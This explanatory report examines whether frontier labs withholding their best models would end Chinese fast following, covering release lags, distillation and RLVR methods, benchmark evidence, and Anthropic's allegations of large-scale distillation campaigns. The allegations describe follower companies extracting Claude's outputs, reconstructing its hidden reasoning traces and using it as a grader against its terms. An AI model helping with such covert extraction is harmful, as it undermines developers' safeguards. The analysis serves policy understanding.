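# Withheld AI Models and the Future of Fast Following

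## Fast following and the argument that withholding could end it

Fast following, in artificial intelligence, means staying a short and roughly steady time behind the leading developer by reusing what the leader has already found or built. In 2026 the leaders are American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the best-known followers are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and MiniMax. Followers have had plenty to reuse because leaders have usually sold access to their best models within months of finishing them. If leaders instead withhold those models and use them for AI research, followers may lose this source of material just as the leaders speed up. This became a practical question in 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to matching it within months.

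### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the developer feeds a neural network an immense amount of text and other material. A language model predicts what comes next in the text, and after each error the training software adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People in the field call this computing power "compute". The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is poor at following instructions.

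Post-training makes the base model useful. The developer typically first trains the model to imitate worked examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the better of the model's own attempts. Sometimes the rewards are based on human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they are based on an automatic check, which suits mathematics problems with known answers and code that has to pass tests. Developers have relied heavily on RLVR for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

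In reinforcement learning, a model that never solves a problem never earns a reward, so the training has nothing to strengthen. This limitation matters a good deal to followers. Developers get around it with cold-start data, which are worked examples that give the model its first successes on a kind of task. People or a stronger model can write these examples. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, though in the strict sense the word covers only training on the probabilities the stronger model assigned to every possible next word.

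### What outsiders can use and what stays inside

Leaders sell much of the access to their models through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the model runs on the developer's machines and returns an answer for a small fee. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call such access "tiered, metered, and logged", meaning that the developer decides what each customer may do, counts the usage and keeps a record. A follower that pays for an API never sees the weights, the training data or the training code, but it gets proof that a capability is possible, a capable assistant for its engineers, and as many answers as it can afford and collect without being stopped.

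Publishing a model's weights gives away far more, because anyone with enough hardware can then download them, run the model in private, study its design and train it further. The developer cannot watch any of this or take the model back. Many of the Chinese followers publish weights, while the American leaders keep those of their best models private.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems that only the developer can use, as do Kwon and Casper. The wider definition fits practice better because a company uses a model before selling access to it and keeps using it afterwards. Staff can also use the model in ways that customers cannot. They may have a version that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, or they may let the model read the company's code and launch training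 runs.

A withheld model is a finished model that the public cannot use, though the developer and perhaps a few chosen partners can. Many models are withheld for a time, and the period from first internal use to public release is called the release lag. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it.

Because of the release lag, a follower trails the leader by two different gaps. The public gap is how far it is behind the leader's best released model, and the true gap is how far it is behind the leader's best internal model. Outsiders can directly measure only the public gap. If the leader releases each model four months after first using it, and the follower matches each model six months after its release, the public gap is six months and the true gap is ten.

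### The appeal of staying close behind

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes fast following as a cycle. A leading developer completes promising research, trains an impressive model, deploys it widely and jumps ahead. Other developers then work out which advances were important, rebuild them and close the gap, until the next jump. Economists would call much of this spillover, meaning that competitors gain knowledge from research they didn't pay for.

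Following may also be China's national strategy. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, that China accepts a lag of one or two years in models while it builds up its chip industry, and expects to win by getting AI into robots, drones and factories faster. That plan is sensible as long as a lag of a year or two isn't decisive. Alexander argues that if American models reached superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) while Chinese models were still approaching it, a head start in drones would matter little.

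Some people think fast following steadies competition between states, because no one stays far ahead for long. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), Drexel counts it among the reasons neither America nor China is likely to win a lasting, decisive lead. Others are less sure that fast following will continue. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman treat the ease of catching up as one of the main unknowns that a country's AI strategy should depend on.

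### The argument in four steps

The case that withholding could end fast following runs like this:

1. Followers depend on releases.
2. Leaders will stop releasing their best models.
3. Those models will speed up the leaders' own research.
4. Followers cannot make up the loss by other means.

Whether followers depend on releases depends on where their progress comes from. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up: it can find better methods itself, replicate the leader's methods, or exploit the leader's models, mostly by training on their outputs. Withholding a model cuts off its outputs almost completely. It interferes much less with replication, because researchers gossip and change jobs, and because rivals can learn which approaches to pursue just from hearing that something has worked. It hardly affects a follower's own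 discoveries. A follower's homegrown progress is the progress it would make with its own compute, staff and data if the leader released nothing. If nearly all of its progress were homegrown, the claim of dependence would be false. If a follower matched withheld models about as quickly as released ones, that would be good evidence that nearly all of its progress is homegrown.

The prediction that leaders will hold back rests on incentives. Stix and colleagues point out that a model able to do AI research replaces a company's scarcest and most expensive labour, and that selling access would give competitors the same help. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, heard similar reasoning when they interviewed 25 AI researchers. They also heard that serving customers uses compute that could go to research, and that a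 released model can be distilled. Interviewees also gave the opposite argument, that developers need revenue and have to show investors that it is growing. The prediction fails if leaders have models that do much of their research and still release the best of them after a short, stable lag. It also fails if only some leaders hold back, since followers can then follow any strong developer that still sells access. One interviewee expected an awkward middle case, in which a company could keep its largest model and regularly release cheaper ones distilled from it, without ever releasing its best.

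Research uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the speed of AI research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of the near future, uses a similar measure. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI assistance, including the time needed to run experiments. The fear is that faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up research further. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, applies the same reasoning to states, where a small lead could grow rapidly once one side automates AI research.

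Uplift might give the leader little advantage. It could stay close to one, because experiments take time and compute however fast ideas arrive, or it could be large for everyone, because followers get similar help from public models or their own. The leader's advantage therefore depends on its uplift relative to the follower's. *Model access for third parties*, a forum post from 2026, expresses this ratio as uplift(T) / uplift(T − δ), where T is the date and δ is how far outsiders' access trails the leader's. The ratio stays constant if uplift grows exponentially but rises if uplift grows faster than that, in which case a fixed release lag puts outsiders at a growing disadvantage. In the post's forecast for February 2029, a leader has an 84-fold uplift in software research, while outsiders three months behind have a 9-fold one; by May the figures are 1,700 and 84. These figures come from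 a speculative model, and the post says they probably overstate the gap.

The last step, that followers have no substitute, is the most vulnerable of the four because it rules out every alternative at once. Followers might buy or rent more compute, pool their research, hire the leader's staff, automate their own laboratories or steal the leader's weights, and the step fails if any one of these works. A follower would refute it by keeping its true gap steady for a year or two while the leaders released nothing near their best. This would be hard to observe. Kwon and Casper stress that internal deployment produces none of the usual signals, such as user reports, independent analysis and press coverage, so outsiders may learn the true gap only in retrospect, if a company eventually releases the model and discloses when it began using it.

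An example with invented numbers shows how the steps combine. Progress is measured in months at the leader's old pace, and a follower starts six months behind, with homegrown progress at 0.7 of that pace. If the leader releases nothing but gets no faster, the gap grows by 3.6 months in a year, to 6 + 12 × (1 − 0.7) = 9.6 months. Suppose the leader also gets a modest research uplift of two. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to extra compute, so doubling the speed of research raises the overall pace to 1.5. The gap then grows by 9.6 months in a year, to 6 + 12 × (1.5 − 0.7) = 15.6 months. A leader that only delays each release by four months is in a weaker position because, unless it also speeds up, its followers lose those four months once and then keep pace as before.

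### Where the argument came from

The idea of machines that design better machines goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s. In 2025, writers connected it to secrecy, mostly in three texts from April. These texts come from a small circle. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote one and co-wrote another, a scenario that the third cites.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report on governance from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, raises the concern that companies will use the most advanced systems internally, perhaps for the systems' entire service life, with no outside oversight. It also gives the main economic reason for withholding them. A company that could go from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions might find the revenue from selling access trivial by comparison. In a winner-take-all market, it would also have good reason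 to keep its systems, and news of them, from competitors.

Kokotajlo made the prediction more bluntly in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that three to nine months typically passed between a capability's first existence and its public announcement. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to stay silent for longer while the system automated their research, because they would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and competitors racing harder. He allowed that secrecy might be impossible if training required something conspicuous, such as learning from millions of customer interactions. He also expected the Chinese government to find out regardless, much as the Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project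 when Congress did not. This weakens the essay as evidence that followers would be left behind, since a state that can spy on the research may be able to copy some of it.

*AI 2027* illustrates the prediction with a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which keeps a model called Agent-2 in house and uses it to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. China falls behind on algorithms because its own models are weaker, and its spies respond by stealing Agent-2's weights. OpenBrain later sells Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker relative of its internal model, but only after American rivals have come close to what OpenBrain had six months earlier. By August 2027 the Chinese developer is just two months behind, but its AI multiplies research speed by 10, while OpenBrain's multiplies it by 25. At OpenBrain's speed, two months produce about four years of algorithmic progress at the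 old pace, so a follower only months behind can still have much weaker models.

None of the three texts examines how much followers gain from releases. An April 2026 essay from Epoch AI considers the problem from the followers' side. It notes that leaders could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for select customers, which would make it hard for followers to keep up through distillation. It separately raises the possibility, which it calls a wildcard, that leaders will use AI to accelerate their own research and so widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays fixed.

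## How followers train on the outputs of released models

To distil a leader's model, a follower sends it many questions, keeps the good replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The claim that followers depend on releases rests partly on how much this training helps. Developers have published enough about their own use of the technique to allow a rough estimate. How far the Chinese followers have relied on American models is much harder to establish, because most of the figures come from accusations.

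### From a question to a trained model

In distillation, a "student" model learns from answers supplied by a "teacher" model. One of the most detailed public accounts is *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes how DeepSeek built a reasoning model called R1 and then used it to train several smaller models. A follower that used another company's model as the teacher would take much the same steps.

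Developers first collect prompts. They prefer questions whose answers a computer can check, because they can then discard wrong answers easily. DeepSeek gathered mathematics problems with known results and 7,655 programming problems from competition websites. The websites keep their test cases private, so DeepSeek had one of its older models write new ones. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's 2026 technical report on its reasoning model of that name, found that for a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), adding prompts helped more than adding answers to each prompt.

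The developer then collects several answers to each prompt, because a language model picks its tokens partly at random and may correctly answer a question on a later attempt after failing the first time. Next, the developer filters the answers. DeepSeek kept only those that were correct, and discarded any that mixed languages or were hard to read. Filtering for correctness may matter less than one would expect. When Microsoft AI trained its model on that model's own earlier attempts, a mixture of right and wrong ones worked about as well as right ones alone.

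The developer then fine-tunes the student model on the teacher's answers. Fine-tuning works like pre-training but uses a small, chosen set of examples. DeepSeek trained its student models on the examples two or three times over. The developer can stop here with a distilled model or continue to reinforcement learning, in which case the examples are called cold-start data.

In RLVR the student stops imitating. Guo and colleagues had their model attempt each question 16 times, checked every answer, and then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

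advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, and each success earns one point. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The software makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failures less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the group contributes nothing. This stage doesn't use the teacher's text, although a follower can still have the teacher write new tasks or grade answers that no automatic check covers.

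### What the text leaves out

A developer that holds the teacher's weights can see much more than the teacher's answers. At every position in a text, a model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, which in Microsoft's model has about 200,000 entries. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "but" 0.3 and "wait" 0.1. With the full probabilities, the student can learn all three numbers from one example. With text alone, it sees only the word that the teacher happened to write. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for a word w and q(w) is the student's, the two kinds of training minimise different errors:

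- full probabilities: −Σ p(w) log q(w), summed over the whole vocabulary
- text alone: −log q(w*), where w* is the word that the teacher wrote

Averaged over many samples, the second error equals the first. A student trained on text therefore learns the same thing in the long run, but from a noisier signal, and it needs far more text to learn about options that the teacher rarely chooses.

Access to the teacher's probabilities also allows on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every token of it. The student therefore gets feedback on each token instead of one reward for the whole answer. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Hugging Face's survey of developers' technical reports, cites an estimate by Alibaba's Qwen team that this method takes about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gives better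 results. Developers mostly use their own models as teachers. For DeepSeek-V4, for instance, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each subject and then used on-policy distillation to merge them into one. So when a Chinese developer reports that it used distillation, it may well have done so without any American model.

A customer of a closed American model normally gets only text. The leaders generally show the final answer, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning, and hide the full reasoning trace. DeepSeek's student models learned mostly from such traces. DeepSeek's mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens, and the published one consists mainly of the model trying an approach, reconsidering it, checking the algebra and starting again, followed by a short solution. Guo and colleagues argue that solutions written by people make poor training material because they often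 omit this reflection and checking. The polished answers that customers see omit it too, so they have the same weakness as training material.

Followers can still use some of a model's output when its reasoning trace is hidden. A correct final answer can serve as the answer key for an RLVR problem. In agentic work, where a model edits files and runs commands over many steps, the customer's software often has to receive each command to run it. The customer then sees the whole sequence of actions, even if the reasoning between them is hidden.

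### How much a teacher saves

The best-measured case is DeepSeek's own. It fine-tuned open Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (weights) on the 804,745 examples it had assembled for R1. An unfinished version of R1 had written the reasoning examples, which made up about three quarters of the set. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion, or about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained R1's base model. DeepSeek did not train the Qwen models with reinforcement learning afterwards.

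The scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly. AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils, and MATH-500 is a set of somewhat easier problems. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
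| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student beats GPT-4o, a leading 2024 model without long reasoning, at contest mathematics but loses badly to it at science and programming. Judging distillation by mathematics alone would therefore greatly overstate its power. Epoch AI ran into the same problem when it converted these results into compute. The students appeared to reduce the pre-training compute needed by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only severalfold on GPQA.

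The comparison between the two 32-billion-parameter models is better evidence of what a follower gains. Both began from Qwen2.5-32B. One was trained on R1's examples, and the other had more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. The distilled model scored higher on every test, by 25.6 points on AIME. Guo and colleagues conclude that small models trained with reinforcement learning alone may never match distilled ones, even with enormous compute. But this is a generous test of what a follower could get from a closed American model, because DeepSeek owned the teacher and had its full reasoning traces. The test also shows only how distillation helps a follower catch up. Every student scored below the teacher on every benchmark in the table, and DeepSeek says that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

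Epoch AI's example of a saving across a broad range of abilities is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI says Olmo 3 outperforms the best open models of its size on several benchmarks. It does on some tests, but the paper claims only that it narrowed the gap overall. An updated version scores 78.1% on AIME 2025, compared with Qwen's 70.9%, but 57.5% on the science test GPQA, compared with Qwen's 67.3%.

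The two models are the same size, so training on one-sixth as many tokens took roughly one-sixth of the pre-training compute. Only part of that saving came from distillation, because the Olmo team also chose its data very carefully and improved its reinforcement learning. Epoch AI therefore treats the factor of six as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models whose outputs they were trained on, but people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The small models do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall.

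Based on this patchy evidence, Epoch AI makes what it calls a weak guess that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold but doesn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If distillation saves a factor of three, it effectively reduces a tenfold gap to a little over threefold. Even Olmo's sixfold saving would leave a gap of about 1.7 times. A follower that lost its teacher model entirely would face the full tenfold gap again, which is the most that withholding could set it back through this channel.

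The quantity of text needed isn't much of an obstacle. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through ten million exchanges at an assumed 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek's student models needed about 4% of that. Even at 1,000 tokens each, ten million exchanges would contain more than twice as much text as DeepSeek's set.

More text also stops helping beyond a certain amount. Microsoft AI found that about a million reasoning traces were enough for a new version of its model to match the old one, and that much larger sets added little. Agentic work needs more exchanges, since one long coding task can take dozens. Still, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a follower has gained.

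### What the accusations cover

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaking its terms of service to collect training data from Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 13 million to MiniMax. In June, Reuters reported that Anthropic had told two US senators in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). That would be about 640,000 a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

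DeepSeek's alleged total is less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to teach Qwen, so if DeepSeek gained much from Claude, it must have chosen its questions well. Anthropic says that in some of them DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, which would make Claude a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. In others, DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. If the accusations are right, hiding the traces evidently deprived followers of something they wanted.

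Much of the other alleged traffic involved agentic coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This matters for withholding because a follower that switches so fast must think the newest model's outputs are much more useful for training than those of the previous one.

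These remain one company's allegations. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, mainly from records of requests that outsiders can't inspect. It also has a stake in the argument, since it supports export controls on chips and cites the campaigns as a reason to keep them. Anthropic also claims that recent Chinese advances depend in significant part on American models, but that doesn't follow from the counts. The counts indicate how much text the companies collected, but not how much that text improved their models. Evidence of improvement is also missing from the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3.

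In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of targeted distillation of American models on an industrial scale, according to the Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

More modest uses are better documented. For the same article, published in November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and building 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers wrote in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese.

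In a third paper, from February 2026, researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o, then almost two years old, to write plans for teams of AI agents. A leader can't prevent this kind of use by withholding its newest model, because the outputs of old models are still good enough for many kinds of training.

Chinese officials responded to American complaints about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July. According to an unnamed US official quoted by Reuters, they defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. Anthropic agrees that distillation is widely used and legitimate, but objects to competitors using Claude for it without permission. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build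 competing models. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general, particularly for manufacturing, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

The two sides disagree most about what distillation has achieved. The US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both views are plausible if Epoch AI's guess is about right. A several-fold saving from using someone else's model is large, but the follower still has to pre-train a good base model with its own compute.

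### Learning to reason without a teacher

There are good reasons to think followers could manage without outside teachers. Imitation gives a model its start, but the large gains come afterwards in RLVR. Another model's text is poor material for that stage because it is full of steps the student would never have taken. A developer can also provide the start without a stronger model. It can sample many attempts from its own model, train on the few that work and repeat, which takes extra compute, or it can pay experts to write solutions. The hardest part of RLVR is building varied tasks with checks that the model can't cheat, then keeping long training runs stable. A follower has to do this work itself, whatever it collects from the leader.

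Epoch AI partly agrees. Drawing on Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers behind Olmo 3, it expects that followers will still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own, however much they distil. Preparing that training can be laborious. To teach its model to fix real software, Microsoft AI narrowed 102 million proposed changes to public code to 4.87 million candidates, and ended up with 265,617 tasks that ran properly and had reliable tests. A follower can't get such tasks by copying a leader's answers, although a capable released model would help its engineers build them.

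DeepSeek provided the best-known demonstration that a model can learn to reason without worked examples. Guo and colleagues trained their base model by reinforcement learning without fine-tuning it first, and rewarded it only for correct answers and the right format. During training, the model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, close to the finished R1's 79.8%. It also began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. The training used 512 chips for about 198 hours, which would cost roughly $202,000 at rental prices, not counting the base model.

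R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore made cold-start data for R1 by collecting thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions and having people and another DeepSeek model clean them up. It did this mostly for users' benefit. The first version of R1 trained on this data scored lower than R1-Zero on AIME, at 59.0%, and further training brought the score back up.

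R1-Zero's base model may have learned from a teacher indirectly. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they added no such text on purpose. They also ran a cleaner test on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, so its data can't have included o1's reasoning traces. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. So a small model can start reasoning without another model's reasoning to copy. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model in the table scored much higher, at 55.5%, though it had a newer base model.

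MAI-Thinking-1 is a more recent and much larger attempt to do without a teacher. Microsoft AI says that it trained the model without distilling any other company's models, used no text from language models in pre-training, and began reinforcement learning from a version that had never seen reasoning traces. The last claim is hard to guarantee because, although Microsoft made "an effort" to remove AI-written text, its web data runs to September 2025, by which time reasoning traces were common online. Microsoft avoided training the model to imitate an outside model's answers, but it still used language models to judge answers, build coding tasks and write synthetic ones. It also trained three specialist models of its own and distilled them into the final model.

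Microsoft sets its scores beside the ones that other developers report for their own models:

| Benchmark | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 94.5 | – | 96.4 | – |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.2 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 90.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (contest programming) | 87.7 | – | 89.6 | 93.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 73.5 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
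| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.8 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 46.0 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 67.9 |

On AIME 2025 it scored 97.0%, ahead of the 95.6% that Anthropic reports for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its developer had never built a reasoning model in house, yet it came close to good models of early 2026 in mathematics and contest programming without imitating any of them. The model trailed them by six or seven points on science and by 19 to 22 on command-line work, where models from Moonshot and DeepSeek, two of the companies Anthropic accuses, do about as well as Anthropic's own.

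Microsoft didn't train its model on command-line tasks of this kind, which may be enough to explain the result in the last row. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distilling from a teacher.

MAI-Thinking-1 is not evidence that a follower short of compute could do the same. Microsoft pre-trained it on about 8,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB200 chips and used 4,864 of the newer GB300 chips for its largest reinforcement learning run. More than four fifths of the chips in that run only generated attempts for the model to learn from. Generating attempts is the compute-intensive part of learning by trial and error, and training on a teacher model's outputs shortens it.

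### Tasks on which the follower never succeeds

The argument against training without teachers starts with groups in which every attempt fails. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, this is about 15% for 16 attempts and 72% for 128, and reinforcement learning can work at those rates. With p at one in a million, only about one in 7,800 groups of 128 attempts contains a success. If an attempt at a long task takes 100,000 tokens, the model has to write about 100 billion tokens for each success, which is as much text as MiniMax may have taken from Claude in total. Sampling many attempts and keeping the good ones doesn't help, because there are hardly any good ones.

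Microsoft AI's method is limited to problems that the model can already solve some of the time. The company first had its model try each problem 16 times and dropped those it never solved. It then gave the model up to 128 attempts at each remaining problem and kept only those it solved 10% to 80% of the time. As the model improves, it moves on to harder problems. Guo and colleagues explain R1-Zero's success in a similar way. They say their base model had seen so much mathematics and code that it could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones. Contest problems suit this approach because they are short, plentiful and available at every level of difficulty.

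Cold-start data is most useful when the available tasks jump from ones the student can already do to ones it almost never solves. A few thousand demonstrations might raise its success rate on a new kind of task from almost nothing to a few per cent, which is enough for RLVR to improve it further. The demonstrations would be a tiny share of the final training, but the student might have made no progress without them. Measuring dependence by how much each stage improved the model is therefore misleading. The usefulness of cold-start data on such tasks also fits Anthropic's accusations, which repeatedly involve agentic coding and tool use. These tasks take many steps, and a model that gets an early step wrong may never earn a reward.

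When the leader withholds a model, followers lose demonstrations of the tasks that only that model can perform. They lack these demonstrations until their own models, or those of any developer that still sells access, begin to succeed at the tasks occasionally. They can still train on the outputs of older released models for anything those models can do. For the remaining tasks, followers can break a long task into shorter ones, pay engineers to demonstrate it, or train a specialist model on neighbouring tasks and use that as the teacher. These methods are familiar, but each takes time, and thousands of human demonstrations of day-long software projects are expensive to collect.

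## What followers learn without using the leader's model

A follower that can't buy the leader's outputs can still learn from the leader's research. It may hear that a method works, read a paper about it, hire someone who worked on it, or buy training data from the same supplier. Most of these spillovers don't depend on the leader selling access to a model. If they are large, a leader that withholds a model denies followers little beyond the chance to distil it.

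### Knowing that something works

Just learning that a result is possible can help a follower. A developer with little compute has to choose among many ideas, most of which will fail. Once a rival has succeeded with one of them, the developer can commit staff and chips to it with much less fear of wasting them. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier that Roger Bannister broke in 1954 and other runners broke soon afterwards. *The State of Chinese AI* (2024), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that Chinese developers chased Western achievements because doing so was "derisked and requires no leaps of faith".

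Suppose a developer has 20 plausible ideas, only one of which works, and needs a month to test each. Finding the right one will take 10.5 months on average. If a rival's announcement narrows the list to four, the average falls to 2.5 months. A follower can use this information as soon as it hears the news, but the information only shortens the search. The follower still has to get the method working and pay for the training.

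### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

The best-documented example is AlphaFold 2, a system from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had long tried to predict that shape from the sequence. At the 2020 round of CASP, a competition held every two years to test prediction methods, AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than any other entry. DeepMind described the system in outline but waited more than seven months to publish the method and let the public use it.

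Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list the five design features that DeepMind had disclosed:

- The network worked directly from sets of related protein sequences, not from statistics calculated from them.
- It used attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of the chain to each other.
- It had two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distances between its parts, and passed information back and forth between them.
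- A further network adjusted the positions of the atoms directly.
- DeepMind trained all of these parts together, from the input sequence to the final shape.

DeepMind's list left out the exact architecture, the error that training minimised and many training tricks. Baek and colleagues, most of whom worked at universities, tried many combinations of the five features. Their first success was a two-track network that did considerably better than their own earlier program. They then added a third track, not on DeepMind's list, for positions in three-dimensional space. They published the result, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its method. A public testing service had been evaluating RoseTTAFold since 15 May, so the team had a working version about five months after the competition.

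RoseTTAFold's average TM-score on the competition's proteins was about 80%, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. TM-score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. Epoch AI read both averages off a chart, and estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2 (1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, compared with 3 × 10²¹).

This is strong evidence that a follower can get close to a withheld model after hearing only an outline of how it works. But these followers were unusually well prepared. The same group had built the second-best method in the competition, and the protein structures it needed for training were public. RoseTTAFold also fell ten points short of DeepMind's model. Baek and colleagues suggest that limited hardware may explain the gap, or that DeepMind had a better architecture or training objective. DeepMind reported using several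 chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold's network needed about ten minutes on one chip.

### The rush to copy o1

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning. It also published a chart, reproduced in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, showing that o1's AIME score rose by a fairly steady amount each time training compute grew by the same factor. Rivals could therefore see that the method worked and that using more compute would improve the results.

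Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had comparable models by January 2025. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports that Moonshot's model matched o1 and scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, about two points below DeepSeek's R1. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues conclude that the main requirements are hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough compute for reinforcement learning. A method with so few requirements is easy to rediscover once a developer knows it is worth looking for. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

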